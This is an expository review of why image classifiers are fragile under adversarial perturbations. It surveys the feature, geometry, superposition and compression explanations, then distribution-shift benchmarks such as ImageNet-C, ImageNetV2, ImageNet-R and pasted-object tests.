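Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, moved the blame from the network to the data. By a feature they mean any function f that turns a picture x into a number, such as how furry the picture looks. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

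$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho, \qquad \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has picked the worst allowed change δ for each picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0$$

A fragile feature (the paper's term is "non-robust") helps classify unaltered pictures but stops being useful under small adversarial changes. If dog photographs always contained a fine pattern with a strength of 0.01 of the brightness range, and other photographs contained its reverse, the pattern would identify dogs perfectly. A budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) would be more than enough to replace the pattern with its reverse. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it favours such a pattern as readily as ears or a tail.

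Real photographs might or might not contain such patterns, and people couldn't see them if they did. Ilyas and colleagues found a way to test for them:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training picture, pick a category at random and search for a small change that makes the network give that answer.
3. Relabel the altered picture with the category picked, so that what anyone would call a dog might now carry the label "ship".
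4. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures and labels alone.
5. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered, correctly labelled pictures.

The visible content of the new training set is nearly useless for predicting the labels, because dogs appear about equally often under all ten. A network that learned only from what people can see should score around 10%, but the new network scored 63.3%. The tiny changes that made the old network answer "ship" must therefore have contained something that correlates with ships in real photographs.

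A harsher version of the experiment gives every picture in a category the same wrong label, such as "frog" for every dog. A network that learns the visible shapes would then call every test dog a frog and score close to zero. The network still scored 43.7%, which means that it often relied on the invisible patterns even when the visible shapes suggested a different label.

This account could also explain transfer, because separate networks should pick up many of the same patterns if those patterns are in the data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled pictures. Attacks on the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures.

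#### Replies to the experiment

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suggested another explanation for this result. The altered pictures might contain faint traces of ordinary robust features of the new category, and Goh calculated that these traces could account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy. This explanation is weaker for the harsher version of the experiment, where the strong visible features of the original category should outweigh any faint traces and lead to the wrong answer.

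*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some attacks don't use features of the data. These attacks push one network towards a wrong answer while holding a group of separately trained copies to the right one, which rules out any pattern the copies share. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test and the original experiment on CIFAR-10. All figures in the table are accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

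| Training pictures | Ilyas and colleagues | Crawford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 94.1% |
| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 62.0% |
| Altered, one fixed new label per category | 43.7% | 33.4% |
| Altered without fooling the copies, random new labels | not run | 11.3% |
| Altered without fooling the copies, fixed new labels | not run | 7.8% |

The original result holds up well, and so does Nakkiran's objection, since the last two figures are close to chance. The changes that fool only one network are also easily undone. When Crawford and colleagues slightly cropped, flipped, rotated or recoloured the altered pictures, the network returned to the correct answer about 86% of the time, whereas changes made by ordinary PGD kept their effect about 95% of the time.

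To find out how often an ordinary attack relies on quirks of a single network, Crawford and colleagues measured how far each successful change moved the answers of the separately trained copies, compared with the normal difference between two categories. At a budget of 3/255, 39.6% of the successful changes moved the copies' answers by less than a tenth of that difference, but at the usual 8/255, only 0.2% did. So at the usual budget, an attack on an ordinary network nearly always uses patterns that other networks share. This supports the 2019 account at the budget that matters most, although the copies all had the same design and might share a quirk of that design.

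In adversarially trained networks, by contrast, the figure was still 36.6% at 8/255 and fell to 3.5% only at 32/255. Adversarial training seems both to make networks rely on sturdier features and to remove many private quirks, and the second benefit can come without the first. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network so that its error stays low when its weights shift a little, cut the number of private quirks. But the smallest change needed to disturb the shared features stayed at 0.013 of the brightness range, compared with 0.051 in an adversarially trained network.

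*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile patterns should be called features. It reports tests with three kinds of self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from pictures without category labels. Robust features remained nearly as useful as whole photographs, while fragile ones were hardly usable. The paper concludes that fragile features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. This narrows the 2019 claim but doesn't overturn it, because the shortcuts still predict the labels of new photographs, and a classifier trained on labels will keep using them.

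If fragile features in the data cause the weakness, removing them from the training pictures should make a network robust without adversarial training. Tests have supported this prediction less well. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt each picture to keep only what an adversarially trained network responds to, and ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures did produce some robustness. In the 2026 repeat, a network trained this way kept 42.2% accuracy under attack at 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network and 83.2% for an adversarially trained one. At 8/255 it kept 2.0%, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues found that most successful attacks on the network at 8/255 used shared patterns again, so fragile features had come back despite the filtering. Robust features may be partly made of fragile ones, in which case filtering cannot remove all the fragile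 features from a set of pictures.

### Geometry

Salvatore and colleagues start from the whole set of pictures that a network would accept as a cat. They call it the network's perceptual manifold for "cat", and define it as every possible picture to which the network gives that label with high confidence:

$$\text{PM} = \{x\in[0,1]^D \;:\; p(\text{cat}\mid x) > 0.9\}$$

D is the number of brightness values, 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Nobody can list such a set, so they sampled it. They began with a picture of pure random noise, adjusted it step by step to raise the network's confidence in "cat", and stopped when the confidence passed 90%. They repeated this from many random starts and measured how many independent directions the resulting pictures varied in. Their main measure was the participation ratio,

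$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where λⱼ is the amount of variation along direction j. If the pictures vary equally in 50 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 50.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for the real photographs in a category. A different method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. An ordinary ImageNet network gave over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

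A set that extends in nearly every direction is hard to stay away from. Salvatore and colleagues worked this out for a simplified case in which the set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random among all possible pictures. The expected squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{dist}^2\big] \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\Big\}^2$$

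where R is the typical radius. The 6 is there because two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, which puts two random pictures at a squared distance of 3,072/6 = 512. With d = 20, the first term is about 509, so the ellipsoid is hardly closer than another random picture would be. With d = 3,060 the first term is only 2, and the distance depends almost entirely on how wide the ellipsoid is.

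In a simulation with radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell from about 500 for the flattest ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. (The formula gives about 11 for the full-dimensional case because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.) An attack that changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 has a squared length of only about 3. The simplified case therefore gives a reason for the distance to shrink as dimension grows, but the distance is still much larger than an actual attack.

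#### The test on 18 networks

If the account is right, robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets, and those sets should lie further from a random picture. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from zero to over 70%. The participation ratio fell from about 3,060 in the least robust network to about 250 in the most robust ones, although none of them was trained to reduce it. The same trends appeared on ImageNet.

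The sampled pictures changed too. Nearly all of them looked like noise, including every sample shown from a network with 43% robust accuracy. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, samples from the three categories with the lowest dimensions were recognisable as a horse, a dog and a deer. These categories had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

Dimension and distance aren't independent measurements in these results. The sampling starts from random noise, which already varies in all 3,072 directions. If a network is so fragile that every starting image needs only a small change, the finished samples are still almost pure noise and vary in nearly all those directions. The dimension can be low only when the search has to move far from the starting image. Some of the agreement between dimension, distance and robust accuracy therefore comes from the method itself.

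A control with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a written description, raises a related doubt. Salvatore and colleagues sampled pictures that fitted descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" far better than real photographs do, and did the same for a meaningless string of letters. The participation ratio was above 135,000 for both, with no statistical difference between them. So the huge dimension is a general property of the model or of the way the samples were made, though it is unclear which, and doesn't come from any richness in the idea of a bedroom.

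#### Are photographs a fair stand-in for what people accept?

The main comparison, 3,060 dimensions for the network and 10 to 20 for people, involved no human participants. The smaller figures describe only the photographs in CIFAR-10. People would also recognize a cat in a drawing, cartoon, negative or badly damaged print, but the figures don't cover such images. They would recognize a cat in a photograph with faint noise too, and the noise can vary independently at all 3,072 input values. The set of images people would accept as cats therefore strictly has all 3,072 dimensions, though faint noise would hardly change its participation ratio.

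The two sets also come from different procedures, since a search produced the network's pictures and people took the photographs. Measuring the network's set using only the CIFAR-10 photographs that it confidently labels "cat" would also give a result close to 10, because these are mostly the same photographs. A fair comparison would have to use one procedure for both, perhaps by letting people steer a random picture towards "cat" through many small choices.

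Photographs are therefore a poor stand-in for the pictures people would accept, and the claim that networks accept exponentially more pictures than people do rests on a guess about how many people accept. Networks probably do accept more, since an ordinary network confidently labels pictures that look like television static "cat". The comparison among the 18 networks doesn't depend on this guess, because every network went through the same sampling.

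### Superposition

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) look for the cause in how a network stores what it has learned. Researchers who study the inside of networks often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the activity of a layer. A layer with 20 units can have at most 20 directions at right angles to one another, but it can store many more than 20 features if their directions overlap slightly and most features are absent from most pictures. This is called superposition. It causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the features that overlap with it appear slightly active too.

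On ordinary pictures only a few features are active at once, and the network learns to filter out the faint interference between them, but an attacker can make that interference add up. Suppose 80 features each overlap with the "cat" direction by 0.1. Activating one of them at a strength of 0.05 adds a negligible 0.005 to "cat". Activating all 80 at that strength, with matching signs, adds 0.4. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear account, except that it applies to features inside the network and can repeat at every layer. This may also explain why the changes look like meaningless noise, since the attacker is nudging dozens of features unrelated to cats.

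The best evidence comes from very small networks, where researchers can measure superposition exactly. Gorton and Lewis trained networks to compress 100 artificial features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was present, because rarer features are easier to pack together. Across 30 networks, the more features a network stored per hidden unit, the more an attack damaged its reconstruction. The damage dipped once, at the point where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

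In the reverse experiment, adversarial training made the small networks more robust and reduced the number of features stored per unit. In the networks compared in detail, average interference was about twice as high without adversarial training as with it. The robust networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the overlaps probably matters as well as their number.

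Small classifiers behave similarly. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that toy networks with two hidden units had 98.7% robust accuracy with two categories and 11.1% with eight. Some of that drop must come from the task getting harder, because with eight categories an attack has more wrong answers to push the network towards.

Evidence from a real image classifier is much weaker. Nobody knows how to control superposition in ResNet18, a standard ImageNet network, or how to measure it directly. Gorton and Lewis measured it indirectly with sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of active components. The rebuilding should be less accurate when more features are packed together. It was more accurate for adversarially trained versions of ResNet18 than for the ordinary version.

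The geometry results suggest another reason for this, though the researchers could think of none. If adversarial training makes a network insensitive to most of the directions in which pictures can vary, its activity may contain less detail to rebuild, whether or not the packing has changed.

If attacks work through interference, attacked pictures should activate more components than clean ones. Measurements in the last stage of ResNet18 only partly support this. PGD raised the average number of active components from 126 to 351, but the one-step attack raised it only to 128. One-step attacks also fool ordinary networks, so on this account they should have raised it more.

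Superposition would also explain why the problem is so hard to fix. Packing lets a network perform like a much larger one, so a robust network of the same size would have to perform worse in some way, and adversarial training does reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. A wider network should need less packing. *Adversarial Risk Bounds* mentions evidence that greater capacity alone can improve robustness, which is consistent with superposition but equally consistent with several other theories.

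### Feature compression

A study by Gao, Lu and colleagues at the University of Iowa, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, compares a trained network with the best possible classifier for the task. In their examples, the ideal classifier gives each input the label of the nearest known example. To fool it, an attacker has to move a picture at least half the distance to the nearest example of another category.

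A trained network may respond to only a small part of the difference between two categories. Let θ be the angle between the direction that actually separates the categories and the direction to which the network is most sensitive. Moving a picture straight towards the other category changes the network's scores at only cos θ times the maximum rate. An attacker who moves the picture in the most sensitive direction can therefore flip the answer with a change about cos θ times as large, or a tenth of the size if cos θ is 0.1.

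This supplies what the linear account lacked. Large differences between cats and dogs don't protect a classifier whose weights mostly point elsewhere.

The group proved that the loss of robustness can be severe. In one of their examples, each input is a sum of d random columns of numbers, each with a plus or minus sign, and the correct label is the sign given to the last column. To give the right label whatever the other signs are, a linear network must respond only to the part of the last column that is at right angles to all the others. The whole column has a length of about √d, but that part has a length of around 1 however large d becomes. A change of roughly fixed size can therefore fool the network, while the change needed to fool the ideal classifier grows with √d, so the network is about 1/√d as robust.

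Tests on small trained networks agree with the theory. With d = 12, the networks had on average 0.36 of the ideal classifier's robustness, and the theory predicted 0.33. This average covers only the 18 of 50 training runs that fitted the training data perfectly and whose weights pointed in roughly the direction the theory predicted.

No ideal classifier is known for real pictures, so the group used a substitute. With handwritten digits, they erased part of a 7 until their network read it as a 1, and took half of that change as the ideal classifier's limit. The attacks needed changes 25% to 82% as large as that limit, so for some digits the network was nearly as robust as the ideal. For ImageNet, they paired four photographs of English springer spaniels with the most similar photographs of Afghan hounds. The attacks needed changes equal to 6% to 8% of half the distance between the paired pictures,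 and the theory predicted 3% to 8%.

The agreement is reasonable for a rough calculation, but it rests on only four pairs. The ImageNet substitute also makes the ideal classifier look more robust than it is, because the nearest Afghan hound in a photo collection has a different background and pose, and an artist could turn a spaniel into a hound by repainting far fewer pixels. With 150,528 inputs, the proven factor of 1/√d is about 0.003, some twenty to thirty times smaller than the ratios measured on ImageNet.

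A stronger objection to the proof is that its linear network must be fragile to do the task perfectly, because only one set of overall weights fits all the labels. Real networks are non-linear and could fit their training pictures in many ways, so the open question is why training produces a fragile fit. The group also derives a similar gap for non-linear networks, but it does so by modelling the sensitive directions as random, which comes close to assuming the answer.

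The group lists the need for more general data, network designs and training methods as a limitation. A short version from March 2026 also has a more careful title, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*.

Researchers use the word "compression" in different senses. Xie, Yi and colleagues (2019) first proposed the idea in *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers*, pointing out that a digit classifier reduces 784 pixels to 10 label scores. But every classifier does that, including a person naming a digit. The newer version is better because it specifies which part of the difference the network discards. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey and colleagues (2026) use the word in another sense, for networks whose weights can be shrunk, and find that this too is in tension with robustness.

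### Which accounts fit together

Most of these explanations could be true at once. Superposition and feature compression both describe ways for many small, coordinated changes to add up to a large one, as in the linear-sum explanation. The geometric explanation describes the result, an enormous set of pictures that the network classifies as cats, and is compatible with almost any cause. For example, a network that responds to only a few directions would produce such a set, because a picture could vary in all the other directions without changing the answer.

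The fragile-features and superposition accounts disagree about whether the harmful changes contain real features of the wrong class. In the fragile-features account, a change that makes a classifier label a dog a "ship" adds a pattern that real ships have, whereas in the superposition account it activates unrelated features that happen to overlap with "ship" inside one network. Lu, of the Iowa group, told the University of Iowa (2026) that fragile features in the training data are not the only cause. The group argues in its paper that a so-called fragile feature may be a small part of a robust one, in which case removing it from the data would be a mistake.

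The mislabelled pictures favour the fragile-features account but don't prove it. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the altered pictures contain faint mixtures of useful features, from which a new network can learn, but they did not test this. Their explanation also requires the new network to pack its features in a similar way to the old one, which separately trained networks may not do. The training data may lead them to do so, since the toy classifiers of 2025 arranged their features more alike when the features tended to occur together in the data, and attacks then transferred better.

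To separate the two accounts, researchers would need artificial pictures whose every feature they had designed. In one test, no faint pattern would predict the label, but the network would be too narrow to give each feature its own direction. This network should be easy to fool if superposition causes the weakness, and robust if fragile features are the whole cause. In the other test, a faint pattern would predict the label and the network would be wide enough to give each feature its own direction, so the predictions would be reversed. Because the researchers would know exactly how they had made the pictures, they could also check the Iowa group's ratio by calculating the ideal classifier instead of using a substitute.

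In work on the geometric theory so far, dimension has fallen only as a by-product of training for robustness. To test whether dimension is a cause of brittleness, someone could train a network directly to accept a lower-dimensional set of pictures, without showing it any attacks, and then run AutoAttack on it. If the network's robust accuracy rose, that would be good evidence that dimension is a cause. If the dimension fell but the network was as easy to fool as before, high dimension would look more like a symptom.

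## Testing image classifiers on new photographs, noise and unusual scenes

Researchers have also built tests that give every classifier the same set of altered or newly collected pictures. They fix the set in advance rather than search for the most damaging change.

### Noise, blur and weather

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by digitally altering the photographs in ImageNet's standard test set. The alterations imitate 15 kinds of damage, including grain from low light, motion blur, fog, frost on the lens and heavy JPEG compression. Each kind has five levels of severity, from barely visible to nearly hiding the object.

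The score for a corruption c compares a classifier's error rates E, summed over the five severities s, with those of AlexNet, an early ImageNet network:

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Averaged over the 15 corruptions, the newer ResNet-50 scored 76.7%, meaning it made about a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet. But it also made fewer errors on clean photographs, 23.9% against 43.5%. For example, if AlexNet mislabels 80% of the corrupted pictures and a newer network with ResNet-50's clean error rate mislabels 60%, the newer network scores 75%. Yet the corruption raised both error rates by almost the same amount, 36.5 points for AlexNet and 36.1 for the newer network. When scored on this rise in errors, ResNet-50 got 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet, so its advantage on corruptions such as fog came from being better at classifying photographs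 in general.

Later models have improved more. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models on ImageNet-C plus four extra corruptions. Their failure rate is the share of a model's originally correct answers that become wrong when the image is corrupted. The table compares ResNet-50 with EVA02-L-14, a version of CLIP trained on two billion captioned web images.

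| Severity | ResNet-50, failure rate | EVA02-L-14, failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4% | 5.4% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 36.9% | 13.2% |
| 4 | 50.9% | 19.4% |
| 5 | 65.4% | 29.6% |

These rates are estimates and are probably about three points too low. Even so, the gap has narrowed considerably and is now small for light damage. At the highest severity, the better model still misclassifies three in ten of the images it gets right when they are undamaged, although people may also misclassify some of those damaged images.

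Much smaller changes can also alter a classifier's output. For a companion test, ImageNet-P, Hendrycks and Dietterich turned each photograph into short sequences of more than 30 frames. In one sequence the picture slides sideways a pixel at a time, and in others it tilts, brightens or changes size in similarly small steps. When the size changed, ResNet-18's label differed between consecutive frames 15.6% of the time, or four to five times per sequence. Some of these differences are harmless, because they include switches between two correct names for a photograph that shows two objects.

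### Random changes within the budget

Noise also allows a direct comparison with the worst case, because a researcher can draw random changes from the same small range that an attacker searches. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, did this for 229 models. For a picture x with correct label y, they estimate

$$\text{PR}(x,\gamma) = \Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big]$$

where δ is a random change that moves each brightness value by at most γ. They average this probability over the pictures that the model labels correctly to begin with. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where a γ of 0.03 is close to the usual attack budget of 8/255.

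| | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 94.9% | 94.2% | 83.8% |
| Correct answers kept, random change up to 0.03 | 97.6% | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Correct answers kept, random change up to 0.12 | 47.1% | 70.5% | 94.9% |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack | 0.0% | 0.0% | 46.3% |

A random change of 0.03 flips the ordinary network's correct answer about once in 42 tries, and nine in ten of the correctly labelled pictures keep their label in at least 99% of random draws. AutoAttack, however, finds a change that causes an error for every picture.

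Zhang and colleagues suggest that there may be little practical need for special training against random changes, since adversarial training already gives the best protection. This overstates the advantage of adversarial training, because their measure excludes pictures that a model misclassifies before any change is made. Multiplying their measure by the model's accuracy on unchanged pictures gives a rough overall score. By that score, the ordinary network is right about 93% of the time for changes up to 0.03, and the adversarially trained one about 84%. The order reverses with stronger noise, to about 45% against 80% at 0.12. The ordinary network, or the one trained on noise, is therefore the better choice when the expected noise is faint.

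The result also depends on the kind of noise. When the random values came from a Laplace distribution instead of a uniform one, the ordinary network kept only 29.8% of its correct answers at a noise level of 0.12. Noise that affects each pixel independently is also only a small part of the changes real photographs undergo.

### New photographs collected the old way

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether classifiers would match their published scores on new, unaltered photographs. They collected a second ImageNet test set, called ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure.

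Recht and colleagues took candidate photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet had used, and kept to a similar range of upload dates. Paid workers then saw grids of 48 photographs and selected those that showed a given category. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also contained original ImageNet photographs, so the researchers could pick ten new photographs per category, 10,000 in total, with the same spread of selection frequencies as the old ones.

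Every model was less accurate on the new photographs than on the original test set, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss equal to roughly five years of progress in the field.

An obvious suspicion was that researchers had spent a decade tuning their models to the old test pictures. If so, the latest models should have gained least on the new ones. Instead the scores lay close to a straight line:

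$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\cdot \text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2\%$$

Each point of accuracy gained on the old test set corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Scores on the old set therefore showed which models were better, but were poor estimates of how often any model would classify new photographs correctly.

Recht and colleagues then drew two more test sets from the same candidates. When they required a selection frequency of at least 0.7, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 11.8 points to 3.2. When they took the ten most frequently selected photographs in each category, accuracy rose by 2.1 points. They had checked all three sets by hand for wrong labels. The selection rule, which few readers of a benchmark would notice, therefore changed the score by about 14 points, more than the difference between most of the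 networks they tested.

### How much of that drop is brittleness

If the new photographs were harder than the originals, or were scored less fairly, part of the drop in accuracy came from the test rather than the models. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that a flaw in the matching step had accidentally made the new set harder.

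They explain it with coins. Suppose someone has trick coins that always land heads and looks for matching ones in a pile of fair coins by flipping each coin ten times and keeping any that land heads every time. About one in a thousand will pass by chance, though it is still fair. Ten workers' votes on a photograph are just as noisy. The Flickr candidates included many more poor examples than ImageNet did, so a candidate with a high measured selection frequency was more likely to be a poor example whose score was high by chance.

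In a simplified model, with n votes per photograph, the new set is a mixture:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}$$

Here each p is a distribution of true selection frequencies, and α and β describe the distribution among the Flickr candidates. With α = β = 2, 29% of the new set resembles unfiltered Flickr images when there are ten votes, and 9% does when there are 40.

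Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each photograph again. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old photographs and 80.7% for the new ones, although the two sets were supposed to match. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that 3.6 points (± 1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

ImageNet's labels are another problem. The benchmark accepts only one answer per photograph, but a photograph of a desk may show a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse, which are all ImageNet categories. For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), human raters rechecked the old test set and approved 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs. They approved none of the proposed labels for the other 3,163, about 6% of the set. For *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), experts reviewed the best classifiers' remaining mistakes and found that nearly half were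 valid answers.

In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) compared the accuracy of 315 models on the original ImageNet validation set and on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs. When only one label per photograph was accepted, accuracy was 6 to 14 percentage points lower on ImageNetV2. When any valid label counted, the drop was 0 to 11 points, and 78 models lost less than one point. The researchers attribute much of the drop under single-label scoring to photographs with several valid labels, which make up about 48% of ImageNetV2 and 16% of the original set.

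Those two percentages come from separate relabelling projects, and *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) supplied the labels for the new set. If its raters approved extra labels more freely, models would score better on the new photographs for that reason alone. There is some sign that they did. An earlier count, which Anzaku and colleagues cite, covered 1,000 photographs from each set and found several valid labels in 34.4% of the new and 30.0% of the old. The 78 nearly closed gaps therefore probably closed less than they appear to have.

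The two corrections overlap, since a cluttered photograph is likely to have both several valid labels and a low selection frequency, so subtracting both in full would count part of the drop twice. The real loss seems most likely to be a few points, and less for the best models. This loss reflects a weakness in the models, because people label the two sets about equally well, according to an experiment cited in Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*.

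### Effective robustness

A raw drop is a bad way to compare models, even on a perfect test set. Suppose one model falls from 80% to 75% on new photographs and another from 90% to 76%. The second is still the better choice for the new photographs, but it has lost far more. Taori and colleagues separate the two things by asking how a model does compared with others that have the same score on the old set:

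$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)\big)$$

The baseline β comes from a curve fitted to 78 ordinary ImageNet models, and ρ is the model's effective robustness. For example, the straight line from ImageNetV2 predicts that a model with 80% accuracy on the old set will get 68.6% on the new one. A model that gets 70.6% instead has an effective robustness of 2 percentage points, even though its accuracy still dropped by 9.4 points.

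One study tested how well the accuracy of 204 models on ImageNet predicted their accuracy on several other image collections, two of which differ from ImageNet much more than ImageNetV2 does. One of these two, ObjectNet, contains photographs of objects against odd backgrounds, rotated or seen from unusual viewpoints, and 113 of its categories match ImageNet ones. Accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on ObjectNet almost as closely as it did on ImageNetV2. Another researcher had found faulty labels in ObjectNet, but accuracy was still substantially lower than on ImageNet after allowing for them.

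ImageNet-A is a useful source of hard photographs, but it is almost worthless for estimating how often a classifier fails. It was built by downloading labelled photographs from Flickr and other sites and keeping only those that a ResNet-50 got wrong. A model that is right on 80% of a set of photographs will score zero on the other 20%, so this selection guaranteed ResNet-50 a terrible score. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 also did little better than guessing, while accuracy rose steeply among networks slightly more accurate than ResNet-50.

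Most techniques meant to make models robust gave no effective robustness on naturally occurring shifts. Doing well on artificial corruptions was at best a weak predictor of doing well on new photographs, which is a serious limitation of ImageNet-C. Adversarial training did help in one setting, where the score depends on the worst of about 20 neighbouring video frames, and added 6.7 points of effective robustness on one collection. But adversarially trained ResNet-50s were 8.5 points less accurate on those worst frames than the same network without adversarial training, because their clean accuracy was much lower.

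### Why broader training data helped

The main exception was training on far more varied pictures. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories instead of 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5. These gains were small compared with the drops in accuracy, which were more than ten points. A large training set did not guarantee a gain. Of two networks that used the same 300 million Google pictures, one had an effective robustness of 1.1 points and the other had −0.2.

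Taori and colleagues left open why more data helps. A likely reason is that ImageNet's training and test photographs share patterns, such as the usual background for a boat or the angle from which chairs are usually photographed. A model trained only on ImageNet can use these patterns to score well on the original test set, but it makes more mistakes on photographs that lack them. A model that has seen boats and chairs in many other settings would rely on these patterns less, so its accuracy would fall less on such photographs.

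Zimmerli and colleagues (2025) also tested their 36 models on ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 paintings, sketches, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. As the training set grew, failure rates fell much faster on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet-C. The web has many paintings and sketches but few photographs with artificial noise added, so a larger training set collected from it mainly reduces failures on the kinds of images it contains.

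Their overall result is less kind to data. They averaged the failure rate over six groups of changes: random shifts in colour and brightness, two families of semi-transparent masks, objects cut out and put on new backgrounds, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. Across models, with training sets from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures, the average fell by about 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in data. But bigger training sets usually go with bigger networks. With both in one formula,

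$$\text{failure rate} = 137.67 - 0.46\log_{10}(\text{pictures}) - 12.53\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

Using a thousand times more pictures then adds 1.4 points instead of 9.5, while using a network with ten times as many parameters (adjustable weights) adds 12.5. The split between data and size is rough because the 36 models also differ in design and training method, so I would not rely on the exact coefficients.

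One CLIP design had an average failure rate of 27.1% when trained on 400 million pictures and 24.3% when trained on 2.5 billion chosen in a similar way. The same design trained on two billion pictures with stricter filtering did better on colour changes but worse when a heavy mask hid much of the object. Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the filter had removed photographs of partly hidden things. DINOv2-G, a large network trained on 142 million carefully selected pictures without labels, had the lowest failure rate of all, at 10.3%.

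The ObjectNet and ImageNet-A scores above are from 2020, when most of the networks tested had been trained only on ImageNet. The scores are therefore poor evidence about models trained on other data.

### An elephant in the living room

Some photographs are unusual because they contain an object that is out of place. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) pasted an elephant from one photograph into another of a living room. They tested object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and label it, rather than classifiers, which give the whole picture one label.

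When researchers moved an image of an elephant around a photograph of a room, one of the best object detectors of the time often missed the elephant, and in one position labelled it a chair. The elephant also caused errors on objects it did not touch. The detector missed a cup and a book, and labelled a chair as a couch.

Rosenfeld and colleagues measured how often a pasted object disrupts detection by sliding pasted objects across 29 pictures and comparing the boxes before and after. They counted a position as affected when the old and new boxes, matched by label, overlapped by less than half on average. This happened in 20.6% of positions, and in 4.5% once they excluded every position where the pasted object covered part of another. Most of the disruption therefore came from hiding objects, which would make them harder for anyone to recognize, but this does not explain the remaining cases.

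One cause is that a detector judges an object partly by its surroundings. In another picture, a detector labelled a half-hidden cat a zebra. Blanking everything outside the cat's box did not change the label, but when the researchers also blanked the background inside the box, the label became "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog". Another possible cause is a clean-up step that deletes overlapping boxes. If adding the elephant eliminates one box, another that the lost box had been suppressing can reappear, and the effect can spread across the picture.

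Pasted objects also have sharp edges and no shadows, unlike objects photographed in the scene, and these artifacts may cause some of the errors.

The nearest recent equivalent is the 2025 study by Zimmerli and colleagues, though it tests classifiers and its images have no second object competing with the main one. The study cut the main object out of 2,055 ImageNet photographs and placed it, at the same size and position, on a new background. On plain black, ResNet-50 lost 18.3% of its correct answers and DINOv2-G lost 8.2%. On a cloudy random texture, they lost 22.3% and 10.8%. So the best models depend much less on the background than ResNet-50 does. But one version of BEiTv2, another recent network, lost 9.8% on black and 61.1% on the texture. Its 85.5% accuracy on ImageNet would not, by itself, have revealed this weakness.

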